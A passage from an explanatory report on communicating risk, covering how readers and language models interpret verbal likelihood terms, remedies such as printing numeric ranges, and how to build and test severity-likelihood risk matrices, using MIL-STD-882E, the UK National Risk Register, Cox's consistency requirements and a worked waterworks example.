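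Negative terms also produce more varied estimates. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, against 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for scales of rare harms, which consist almost entirely of negative terms.

Even when readers agree on the number a word stands for, they may not make the same decision. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) compared the reservation prices (the limits at which people would trade) of 51 people who saw numerical likelihoods and 149 who saw verbal ones, using statistical matching to allow for how people translated the words. The groups set different prices at medium, high and very high likelihoods, but the evidence is weak because the differences were significant only at the 10% level.

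### Comparing the remedies

Most organisations rely on a glossary, a table of terms and ranges somewhere in the report. Budescu and colleagues tested this approach with sentences from IPCC reports. Some people saw only the words, some could consult the IPCC table, and some saw the range printed beside each word. Wintle and colleagues report that in one of these studies, people's best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time with no guide, 19% with the table and 30% with the printed range. The table made no useful difference, and in another survey by Budescu's group, people opened it only about one time in eight. The printed range again worked better in a replication across 24 countries and 17 languages.

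Even 30% is poor. The IPCC's nested bands may be partly to blame, because few readers would guess that "likely" officially covers everything from 66% to 100%. The US scale has no such nesting, and Wintle and colleagues obtained much better results with it. They randomly assigned 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, to one of four formats, and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports:

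- With the words alone, readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average.
- With a link to the table, the overlap was 39%.
- With a pop-up that showed the range when the reader moved the mouse over the word, it was 40%.
- With the range in brackets after the word, it was 66%.

Fewer than half of the people with a link or pop-up used it. Among those who did, the overlap was only 44% and 49%, so ignoring these aids explains only part of the failure. People who used the link typically opened the table for two of the eight statements and presumably relied on memory or habit for the rest.

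Ho and colleagues asked people what each likelihood term meant to them and set the scale's ranges to match, instead of trying to change how readers understood the terms. Their "peak value" method plots the distribution of people's best estimates for each of two neighbouring terms and puts the boundary where the curves cross. Their "membership function" method has people rate how well each probability fits a term, from "not at all" to "absolutely", and averages the ratings. It then assigns each probability to the term with the highest average rating.

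They built a climate scale from American answers and checked it against British and Australian ones. With the membership method, 50% of British and 45% of Australian best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 27% and 25% for the IPCC's ranges. They then built an intelligence scale from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts and checked it against those of 27 British analysts. Agreement averaged 79%, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the British defence intelligence scale of the time. The version built with the peak-value method reached only 58%.

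These gains are large, but the fitted climate scale has drawbacks. It defines "likely" as 40–75%, so an event with a 45% chance counts as "likely" even though it will probably not happen. This is partly because the study covered only four terms, none of them for the middle of the scale. The fitted scale also widens "very unlikely" from the IPCC's 0–10% to 0–15%, and a wider band includes more answers even if readers understand the term no better. The waterworks couldn't derive its bands from everyday usage, because everyday usage puts everything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000,000 in a single category.

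The most radical remedy is to leave out the words and give only numeric ranges. Mandel and Irwin showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a five-term NATO scale, then an invented intelligence report on 1,000 displaced civilians. The report gave the probability as a word, a word with its range, or the range alone. Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of best estimates fell within the official range when the report used only a word. The figure was 69% when the report gave the range, with or without the word.

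The people who saw only a word had read the scale moments earlier and could look at it again before answering, yet their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or close to 50%. Some of them had seen a version with no numbers, like the undefined lists of terms in many risk matrices. Their best estimates were not significantly worse than those of people who had seen the numbers. The numbered scale did better only on the measure of overlap, by 40% to 33%.

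Almost a quarter of those who saw only a word answered exactly 50%, compared with 3% of those who saw only numbers. About one in ten answered around 50% and gave no range on either side, and Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people couldn't turn a word into a number at all. Another possible explanation is that readers with no other figure to use may have taken 50% from the test sentence, which said it was likely or unlikely that *half* of the civilians would survive (or die, in another version). Answers could therefore cluster less at 50% with other sentences, and Wintle and colleagues found nothing so extreme.

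Each figure in the table below is the share of best estimates that fell within the applicable range. The studies used different people and scales, so comparisons are valid only within a row.

| Remedy | Study | Comparison | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a glossary | Wintle and colleagues | 59% (words alone) | 64% |
| Pop-up range | Wintle and colleagues | 59% (words alone) | 65% |
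| Range printed beside the word | Wintle and colleagues | 59% (words alone) | 82% |
| Range printed beside the word | Mandel and Irwin | 40% (word after glossary) | 69% |
| Range alone | Mandel and Irwin | 40% (word after glossary) | 69% |
| Scale fitted to usage, British public | Ho and colleagues | 27% (IPCC scale) | 50% |
| Scale fitted to usage, British analysts | Ho and colleagues | 53–56% (official scales) | 79% |

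On this evidence, an organisation that keeps using likelihood words should print the numbers beside them every time. Mandel and Irwin go further and advise dropping the words. They point out that the range in "unlikely (10–40%)" defines the word, but readers may take it as the analyst's estimate for this particular event. Without the word, the writer can give a range that fits the event.

However, the tie between the two formats doesn't show whether bare numbers are as easy to remember or act on, because someone who has just read "60–90%" can state the analyst's probability by copying a figure from that range. Even so, nearly a third of readers gave a best estimate outside the range. The waterworks could keep its words and avoid the misunderstanding by printing the estimate itself after them, as in "very unlikely, about 1 in 20,000 a year".

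Staff may at first object to putting numbers beside likelihood words. A Canadian intelligence unit did so from 2004 to 2011, in the style of "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, its members initially worried that the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them. Pictures are a less promising way to avoid the objection, since Dhami and colleagues found that showing probability by the darkness or thickness of lines on a chart worked no better than words.

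### Language models as readers

Language models now help to draft and review risk reports, so they also need to interpret the scale correctly. In an early test, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings of some English terms but not others, and diverged further in Chinese contexts.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to 11 terms and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. As a group, the models ranked the terms in the same order as people did and gave similar probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they gave most other terms higher probabilities. The gap was widest for "possible", which the models put at 51% and people at 37%. Asking a model to explain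 its answer usually made its numbers steadier but did not remove the bias.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. On average, the second number was off by 4.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points, and GPT-5.4 nano by 27, more than if it had answered 50% every time. A company that uses a small, cheap model to check thousands of documents could therefore get nearly useless readings.

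*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine language models, most of them small, on the opposite task, choosing one of the seven IPCC terms to describe a simulated prediction. GPT-5.4 always chose the same word for the same input, and its choices were on average 8 percentage points from the middle of the official range. Most of the others were 24 to 41 points away. The stakes made no consistent difference, whether the prediction concerned cancer or a restaurant. All nine models did much worse at describing how certain a prediction was, using phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the data, so any confidence statement a model writes for a risk report needs checking.

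The two studies found errors in opposite directions. If a model uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than people do, as Petridis and colleagues found, its words will make risks sound smaller than it estimated. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models' words tended to overstate likelihood. There is no single correction, because one study used people's ordinary readings as its benchmark and the other used official ranges.

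Context also affects language models. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten models what probability a speaker had in mind. Seven gave broadly human-like answers, but the models' answers depended much more than people's on whether the speaker's statement was true. This resembles the base-rate effect in human readers. A model trained on reassuring texts about chlorine storage might give "a leak is unlikely" a lower number than the engineers intended.

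Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fit a separate scale to each model. They first tested whether human values for 115 phrases predicted when the models' answers were correct. The human values usually did better than chance, but they did worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. They then estimated the values from each model's record instead, so if 90% of a model's answers marked "likely" are correct, "likely" gets a value near 90%. Unlike the scales of Ho and colleagues, this one depends on how often the speaker is right, so it needs many questions with known answers, which rare accidents don't provide.

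Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so an organisation should test the model it uses. The organisation can give the model the same questionnaire as its human readers, include the official scale in the prompt, and use the same likelihood term for both a common event and a rare one. If the model gives "very unlikely" a probability of 1 in 50 for a pump failure but 1 in 50,000 for a burst tank, it is not applying the scale.

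## Building a severity-likelihood matrix

A risk matrix adds severity to a likelihood scale. To build one, an organisation defines its severity and likelihood bands, chooses their number and width, sets the unit of exposure for likelihood, and then assigns a risk rating to each cell. The US military and the British government both publish matrices, and they made different choices at almost every step.

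### Two official matrices

The military matrix is part of MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, the practice of finding hazards in equipment and reducing them. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information* dates the first edition to 15 July 1969. Edition D, the department's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), replaced a 1993 edition, and edition E, the department's *System Safety* (2012), replaced edition D. Edition E is still in force, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as current. A briefing from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, links the amendment to a Pentagon plan for reducing harm to civilians. The definitions and ratings below come from the 2012 text.

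The standard probably reached industry through contracts. When a contract requires it, the contractor must use its definitions and matrix or a formally approved adaptation of them. Companies then wrote it into their own rules. For example, SET's *System Safety Program* (2011), a draft corporate standard, translates the military matrix into a five-by-five one it calls "conventional". Civilian standards have also begun to enter military work. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) explains how military projects can use a car industry safety standard, partly because the military one gives little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk. According to the NDIA briefing, the Pentagon was also drafting a query to civilian standards bodies about writing or adapting a standard to meet its needs.

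The British matrix appears in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified government assessment. The register came out in July, and the accompanying government guide, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), counts 95 risks and scenarios, from cyber attacks to heatwaves. The military matrix rates hazards in a single system, such as a missile launcher, whereas the British one compares dangers to a whole country.

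### What a position on the grid stands for

Severity and likelihood have to describe the same outcome, because most hazards can turn out in several ways. At the waterworks, only one large chlorine leak in ten would put people in hospital. An assessor who combined the severity of the hospital cases with the likelihood of any large leak would therefore overstate the risk tenfold. Here, the matching figures are a severity of 20 people in hospital and a likelihood of 1 in 20,000 a year.

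British assessors deal with this by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, the scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. This makes the entries comparable, but they depend on how assessors interpret "highly unlikely", because excluding more outcomes would give every risk a milder scenario with a higher likelihood. An organisation can avoid the problem by placing two or three outcomes of the same hazard on the matrix separately. The British register does this where outcomes would differ substantially in impact or need different planning.

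### Defining the severity bands

MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories:

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
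| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A mishap (the standard's word for an accident) belongs in a category if it could meet any one of the criteria. This is convenient, but it treats a death and a $10 million loss as equally severe. Anyone who puts several kinds of harm on one scale makes such a value judgement, and it is better to make it openly. The dollar thresholds also need updating as prices rise, and edition E raised them.

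The top category has no upper limit, so a mishap that kills one person and one that kills 300 are both catastrophic. That may be tolerable for a standard whose users mostly want to prevent any deaths, but it would not help a national register rank its risks, since nearly every entry could kill someone. The British scale therefore sets a much higher threshold for "catastrophic". Its five impact levels are minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic, and ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that the 2023 register associated the highest level with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage.

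British assessors score each risk on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes combining these scores into one, and the 2026 guide adds that the most severe consequences drive the result. A plain average would hide one severe score among six mild ones. In 2026 the government raised its rating for the loss of drinking water to "catastrophic" after new analysis found much larger effects on essential services than it had expected.

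### Defining the likelihood bands

The military standard describes each likelihood level in words, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. A guidance appendix adds example probabilities, which are not mandatory.

| Level | Single item, over its life | Fleet | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | Likely to occur often | Continuous | 1 in 10 or more |
| B. Probable | Will occur several times | Frequent | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
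| C. Occasional | Likely to occur at some time | Several times | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| D. Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in 1,000,000 to under 1 in 1,000 |
| E. Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Unlikely but possible | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Under the standard, no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can move a hazard to this level.

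The standard lets each programme choose the unit of exposure for these probabilities, and suggests options including the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, miles driven and years of service. The life of one item doesn't work with the example numbers, because a mishap that is "likely to occur at some time" in an item's life can't have a probability below 1 in 100 over that life. The words and numbers match for an item with a few hundred exposures. If a launcher fires 300 missiles in its life, a "probable" mishap would happen 3 to 30 times on average, an "occasional" one 0.3 to 3 times, and a "remote" one at most 0.3 times.

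The same numbers would not work per flight hour for an aircraft that flies 90,000 hours, because a mishap with a probability of 1 in 2,000 per hour would count as "remote" but happen about 45 times in the aircraft's life. A programme therefore has to choose its unit before setting the numbers. Edition E requires programmes to document any numerical definitions they use, and the appendix also calls for them to state the fleet size. In a bulletin, the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness uses flight hours or sorties, and tells engineers to look for probabilities that will rise or fall as the aircraft ages.

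Where data exist, they are generally preferable under the standard to the verbal descriptions. For software, the standard replaces likelihood with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware, because past failures of other programs are little help in predicting those of a new one. A second grid combines five categories of control, from "autonomous" to "no safety impact", with severity to set the amount of analysis and testing required. Autonomous software that could kill someone needs the most, including a review of its code, and developers who skip that work have to record a high risk. The standard states that this grid is not an assessment of risk, although it looks like one. The grid is a sensible substitute when any probability would be a guess.

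The British register uses percentage bands for likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These are chances of the scenario happening at least once in the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because such threats change faster. The different periods mean that the two groups are not quite comparable, although the government describes the comparison as like for like. A 5% chance works out to about 1% a year over five years but about 2.5% a year over two. A terrorist attack and a flood at the same point on the grid can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 in yearly likelihood, or more than half a band. A single period for all risks would remove the difference.

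These bands separate rare events that the intelligence yardstick groups together. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the three lowest bands all correspond to "remote chance", while the top band covers everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain". The government explains that the register needs little detail above 25% because every risk in it is fairly unlikely.

### Choosing the width and number of bands

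Linear bands are equally wide, such as 0–20% and 20–40%. They suit quantities that vary by a factor of ten or less, such as the chance that each of several building projects finishes late. Risks to life usually vary far more. Suppose the waterworks also has a 1 in 300 chance each year of a filter failure that lets bacteria into the drinking water and puts 400 people in hospital. The expected harm is 1.33 hospital admissions a year, more than a thousand times that of the chlorine release. On a grid with likelihood bands of 20 percentage points and severity bands of 2,000 people, both hazards would be in the cell for the lowest likelihood and severity.

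Logarithmic bands solve this by multiplying each boundary by a constant factor to get the next. The British likelihood bands rise by a factor of five, so a risk in one column is about five times as likely as a risk in the column before. The military money bands rise tenfold, and "probable" and "occasional" each span a factor of ten. But "remote" spans a factor of a thousand, so mishaps with probabilities of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 900,000 are both "remote". An uneven band like this is easy to overlook in a table of words.

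The bands at either end need a separate check because they are usually open-ended. The earlier British method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry described, had a minimum of 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.005% over five years. If that minimum still applies, the bottom band runs from 0.005% to 0.2%, a factor of 40, compared with a factor of five for the bands above it. Without a minimum, the bottom band would run down to zero.

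The number of bands needed depends on the range of risks and the width of each band. If the least likely harm worth recording has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and the most likely 1 in 10, the probabilities span a factor of 100,000, which requires five tenfold bands or about seven fivefold ones. The military matrix has five active levels of likelihood and four of severity, and the British one has five of each. Extra bands help only if assessors can tell neighbouring ones apart. Engineers whose estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, for example, gain nothing from twofold bands. Kent cut his likelihood terms from eleven to five for this reason.

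### Rating the cells

MIL-STD-882E sorts its combinations into four ratings:

| Severity | A. Frequent | B. Probable | C. Occasional | D. Remote | E. Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2. Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3. Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4. Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

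At every likelihood level, a catastrophic hazard rates "medium" or higher and a negligible hazard rates "medium" or lower. The rating also affects who may accept the risk.

Each cell has a code, such as 3D for a marginal mishap with a remote likelihood. According to an NDIA briefing on edition E, these codes replaced risk values of 1 to 20. The change is a small but useful improvement because people won't try to average codes like 3D and 1E.

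The British government groups its most sensitive risks by theme and plots each group at the average of its members' scores, which can understate how likely the group is. If a group contains two attacks, one scoring 1 for likelihood and the other 5, the group scores 3, or 1–5%. But the chance that at least one of them happens is above 25%, because it can't be lower than the chance of the more likely attack.

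Some organisations rate cells by multiplying the row number by the column number. On logarithmic bands this gives wrong answers, even when every band has the same width. With tenfold bands on both axes, severity 1 with likelihood 5 has about the same expected harm as severity 3 with likelihood 3, because the first is a hundredth as severe and a hundred times as likely. Multiplying gives 5 and 9, while adding gives 6 for both. Cells of equal expected harm therefore lie along diagonals on such a grid, and an organisation that cares only about expected harm should give every cell on a diagonal the same rating. One that particularly fears disasters can raise the ratings on the severe side, as the US military has done, but should record that it did so on purpose.

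### How people read the finished grid

A grid with logarithmic bands helps only readers who notice that the bands are logarithmic, and many don't. In a survey of professional ecologists, 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes, compared with 93% for graphs with linear scales.

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) cited that survey and tested whether a better design could help. They ran two randomised online experiments with a total of 2,699 people, recruited to match the UK population by age and sex. Participants saw invented flood risks on a scale with the National Risk Register's likelihood bands. They answered easy questions about a risk's position and another 18 that involved comparing risks, such as judging which of two risks had its likelihood cut more.

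In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. The average scores on the 18 comparison questions were 7.60 for the standard matrix, 7.20 for square cells, 7.75 for enlarged cells and 7.21 for text. Only the matrix with enlarged cells scored significantly higher than text, by about half a question. The standard matrix, which most organisations use, had no clear advantage over text.

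The second experiment, with 1,273 people, dropped the square cells and added two other changes. Half the participants saw bands numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the rest saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The explanation of the bands was either in a separate key or built into the axes (or into the sentences of the text version). Everyone learned that each level was five times the previous one. The average scores out of 18 were:

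| Labels and key | Standard matrix | Enlarged cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5, built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625, built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The geometric labels (1 to 625) raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39, or from 42% of the questions to 58%. Part of this gain was almost automatic, because some questions asked how many times likelier one risk was than another, and the new labels made the answer easy to read off. Without those questions, the effect size (on a measure where 0.1 is small) fell only from 0.41 to 0.34, so most of the improvement was in understanding other comparisons. The labels made people slightly worse at the easy questions, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar.

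Enlarging the cells helped much less. The enlarged matrix averaged 9.28, the standard one 9.11 and text 8.57, and no two formats differed significantly on the comparison questions. When Sutherland and colleagues included the easy questions, both matrices did better than text, but the enlarged one still did no better than the standard one. Text with geometric labels and a separate key scored 10.91, higher than either matrix with the same labels and key. Building the key into the axes made no significant difference overall. It seemed to help readers of the matrices but hurt readers of the text, where the sentences became long and dense.

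The participants were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time. A grid may have a larger advantage over text when there are 95 risks, because the text would run to many pages. People who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard design, so an organisation that changes its labels should train its existing users. The experiments didn't test colours. Even so, the evidence for geometric labels is strong enough to act on. They cost nothing, and 35% of people preferred them, compared with 42% who preferred 1 to 5.

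The British government's 2023 matrix uses boxes that grow in size, the change the results favour less, and still numbers the bands from 1 to 5. It does print the percentages on the axis, as does Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a local version that uses the same likelihood bands and sorts risks into low, moderate, severe and critical.

Sutherland and colleagues also changed how they wrote small probabilities. Their first experiment used phrases such as "1 in 500 to 1 in 100", although more people misjudge which of two risks is larger when the denominators differ. Their second experiment gave every likelihood as a number out of 500. A matrix's likelihood axis should also use one denominator throughout, but a questionnaire can ask "1 in how many?" because people need a way to express very rare events.

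### A five-by-five grid for the waterworks

The waterworks can now build its own matrix, measuring severity as the number of people in hospital and likelihood as chances in 100,000 in any year. Both scales rise tenfold from one band to the next. The geometric labels are in bold, with the ranges beside them. Each likelihood band includes its upper limit.

| Likelihood in any year | **1** (1–9 people) | **10** (10–99 people) | **100** (100–999 people) | **1,000** (1,000–9,999 people) | **10,000** (10,000 people or more) |
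|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** (more than 1,000 in 100,000) | Medium | High | High | Very high | Very high |
| **1,000** (more than 100, up to 1,000 in 100,000) | Medium | Medium | High: *contaminated water* | High | Very high |
| **100** (more than 10, up to 100 in 100,000) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **10** (more than 1, up to 10 in 100,000) | Low | Low: *chlorine release* | Medium | Medium | High |
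| **1** (up to 1 in 100,000) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The grid labels its likelihood bands with numbers instead of words. The waterworks' four terms each cover a factor of a hundred, so each of these narrower bands would need a new term, and numbers describe the bands better.

Each rating is based on the product of the two labels. Multiplying them is reasonable here because the labels keep the proportions between the bands. A product of 100 or less is low, 1,000 to 10,000 is medium, 100,000 to 1,000,000 is high, and anything above that is very high. The chlorine release, at 5 in 100,000 and 20 people, gets 10 × 10 = 100. The contaminated water, at about 333 in 100,000 and 400 people, gets 1,000 × 100 = 100,000. The second product is 1,000 times the first, which is close to the true ratio of 1,333 between their expected harms. The match won't always be this close, because a risk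 can be anywhere within its cell, so the matrix can rank risks in the wrong order.

In the second column, the rating changes from low to medium at 10 in 100,000, which equals the waterworks' limit of 1 in 10,000. But that limit applies to any release that puts residents in hospital, and the first column allows a low rating up to 100 in 100,000. A release that would put five residents in hospital, with a likelihood of 50 in 100,000, would rate as low and still break the limit. The managers need to either keep the numeric limit alongside the grid or give harm to the public its own column.

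A single point also makes an estimate look more certain than it is. In the 2023 British register, lines extending from each dot show the uncertainty. If the chlorine estimate could be ten times too low, its line would reach 50 in 100,000, where the rating is medium. The managers ought to know that before they rely on the "low" rating.

Safeguards move a hazard across the grid. A second filter that makes contamination ten times less likely would move the hazard down one row, from high to medium. An early warning that cut the number of people in hospital from 400 to 40 would move it one column to the left, also to medium. Either way the expected harm falls to about 0.13 admissions a year, so the two safeguards are equally good by both the grid and the arithmetic. Participants in both British experiments slightly preferred reducing impact in choices like this one, whichever format they saw.

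## Testing whether a matrix ranks risks in the right order

The waterworks' grid correctly rated the contaminated water above the chlorine release, but two hazards are too few for a good test. A thorough test would compare ratings with expected harm for every pair of hazards that could appear on the grid. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzes how risk matrices in general do on such a test and finds that they can give the same rating to very different risks, rank risks in the wrong order and sometimes do worse than a coin toss.

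### Cox's three requirements

Cox measures likelihood (p) and severity (c) on scales from 0 to 1 and defines risk as p × c, which is expected harm. Red is the highest rating and green the lowest. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his three requirements and their proofs.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
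| Weak consistency | Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. | p₁c₁ > p₂c₂ whenever (p₁, c₁) is red and (p₂, c₂) is green |
| Betweenness | A straight line along which likelihood and severity both rise can't go from green to red without crossing a cell of another colour. | If (p₁, c₁) is green and (p₂, c₂) is red, with p₂ > p₁ and c₂ > c₁, then (p₁ + t(p₂ − p₁), c₁ + t(c₂ − c₁)) is neither colour for some t between 0 and 1 |
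| Consistent colouring | A cell that shares risk values with green cells but not red ones is green, and the reverse for red, unless the cell has to separate the two colours. | With R(X) as the range of p × c in cell X: X is green if R(X) overlaps R(green) only, and red if it overlaps R(red) only |

Weak consistency is a modest requirement because it covers only the two extreme ratings. Betweenness prevents a tiny change in an estimate from turning a green hazard red. Consistent colouring is a compromise. Ideally, equal risks would always have the same colour, but all risks of size k lie on the downward-sloping curve p = k/c, which a grid of rectangles cannot follow exactly.

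### What the requirements imply for the colours

In a weakly consistent matrix, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell and the red cell to its right both cover likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.6 and meet at a severity of 0.5. A hazard at the top of the green cell, with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.49, has a risk of 0.294. One at the bottom of the red cell, with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.51, has a risk of 0.204. The green hazard has the higher risk, which violates weak consistency.

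A grid therefore needs at least three colours to rank risks consistently. The waterworks' first grid had only red and green. It would rate a release red if it had a 1 in 9,000 chance a year of putting one resident in hospital, but green if it had a 1 in 11,000 chance a year of putting 1,000 in hospital. A two-colour grid can still record a separate likelihood limit for each class of severity, because each limit is a straight edge, so it fails only when someone uses it to rank hazards.

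Red cells can't appear in the bottom row or the left column either. Both scales start at zero, so every cell along those edges includes risks close to zero, which are smaller than some risks in the green corner.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid with equal bands meets all three requirements. Each cell below shows its colour and the range of p × c inside it.

| Likelihood | Severity 0–1/3 | Severity 1/3–2/3 | Severity 2/3–1 |
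|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3–1 | Green: 0–0.33 | Yellow: 0.22–0.67 | Red: 0.44–1 |
| 1/3–2/3 | Green: 0–0.22 | Yellow: 0.11–0.44 | Yellow: 0.22–0.67 |
| 0–1/3 | Green: 0–0.11 | Green: 0–0.22 | Green: 0–0.33 |

The bottom row and left column share risk values with the green corner but not with the red corner, so they are green. The cells beside the red corner have to be yellow because they also touch green cells. The centre has to be yellow too, or a diagonal line could pass directly from green to red through the point where the two cells meet.

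A four-by-four grid with three colours also has only one solution, in which the left column and bottom row are green, the four cells at the top right are red, and the other five are yellow. Krisper prints one of the two solutions for a five-by-five grid.

These colourings can be hard to accept. On the three-by-three grid, a 30% chance of the worst possible harm is green, although its risk of 0.30 is more than twice that of some yellow hazards in the centre. This can happen because the requirements guarantee the correct order only between red and green hazards.

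Few designers meet even this standard. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, reviews 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices as good practice, and shows that every one broke at least one of Cox's rules. It illustrates a common fault with a grid on which a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow. That risk has an expected loss of $12.5 million, while the largest expected loss among the red examples is $11.25 million. Eight of the papers used grids with this structure.

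### How many pairs a grid can put in order

Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. On the three-by-three grid, for example, a reader who sees only the colours can be certain of the order only when one hazard is red and the other green. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, the probability of this is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. On the four-by-four grid it is about 22%.

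The three-by-three grid guarantees the right order for only 12% of pairs. In 43%, both hazards have the same colour, so the grid gives no order. In another 44%, one hazard is yellow and the other isn't, and the colours usually give the right order but don't guarantee it. These percentages assume that hazards are spread evenly, which real hazards aren't, so an organisation should run the same count on its own list.

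### Range compression

If each likelihood band spans a factor of a and each severity band a factor of b, the largest risk in a cell can be almost a × b times the smallest, or almost 100 times with tenfold bands on both axes. The cell that holds the waterworks' chlorine release also covers a hazard with a yearly likelihood of 1.1 in 100,000 that would put 10 people in hospital, and one with a yearly likelihood of 10 in 100,000 that would put 99 in hospital. The second hazard's expected harm is 0.0099 admissions a year, 90 times the first's 0.00011.

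A rating usually covers several cells, so it groups together a wider range of risks than a single cell does. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) placed 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions on a grid with logarithmic scales. The infections rated "low" had calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

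Open-ended bands are even worse. Thomas and colleagues point out that if a grid's top severity band starts at $20 million, a $20 million loss gets the same severity as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout. A Wolters Kluwer article similarly criticises an example severity table from the International Civil Aviation Organization for putting an accident that kills one or two people in the same category as the loss of a whole aircraft with mass casualties.

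### Rank reversal

Range compression hides differences, while rank reversal gets the order wrong. Suppose one hazard has a probability of 0.0009 a year and would kill 90 people, and another has a probability of 0.0011 a year and would kill 11. Their expected harms are:

0.0009 × 90 = 0.081 deaths a year

0.0011 × 11 = 0.0121 deaths a year

The first is about 6.7 times as large. On the MIL-STD-882E matrix, both hazards are "catastrophic". With a year as the unit of exposure and the standard's example probabilities, the first is "remote" and rates "serious", while the second is "occasional" and rates "high". The boundary at 0.001 falls between their probabilities, and the difference in deaths doesn't affect the ratings because both hazards are in the same severity band.

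The waterworks' grid has the same fault. It rates a release "low" if it has a likelihood of 9 in 100,000 and would put 90 people in hospital, but "medium" if it has a likelihood of 11 in 100,000 and would put 11 in hospital.

A designer can find such reversals by writing down the lowest and highest expected harm that each rating allows. On the waterworks' grid, "low" stops just below 0.01 admissions a year and "high" starts at 0.1, so no hazard rated "low" can have a greater expected harm than one rated "high", though neighbouring ratings overlap. The check also reveals a flaw in the top row, which covers probabilities from 1% a year to certainty. A hazard that is almost sure to put nine people in hospital every year rates only "medium", although its expected harm is about 90 times the smallest that rates "high". Splitting the row at 10% would fix this.

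A reversal can also come from how assessors count events. Krisper describes an example from Cox about two fuel leaks under the older MIL-STD-882C. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably count as "frequent". A one-ounce spill is "negligible" and rates "medium", while a 10-pound spill is at least "marginal" and rates "high". Over a week, though, the small leak releases far more fuel:

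1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds

The small leak releases over five times as much as the large one but gets the lower rating. The current edition rates the two leaks in the same order. An assessor who noticed the problem could avoid it by rating a week's leakage instead of a single spill.

### When a matrix does worse than a coin toss

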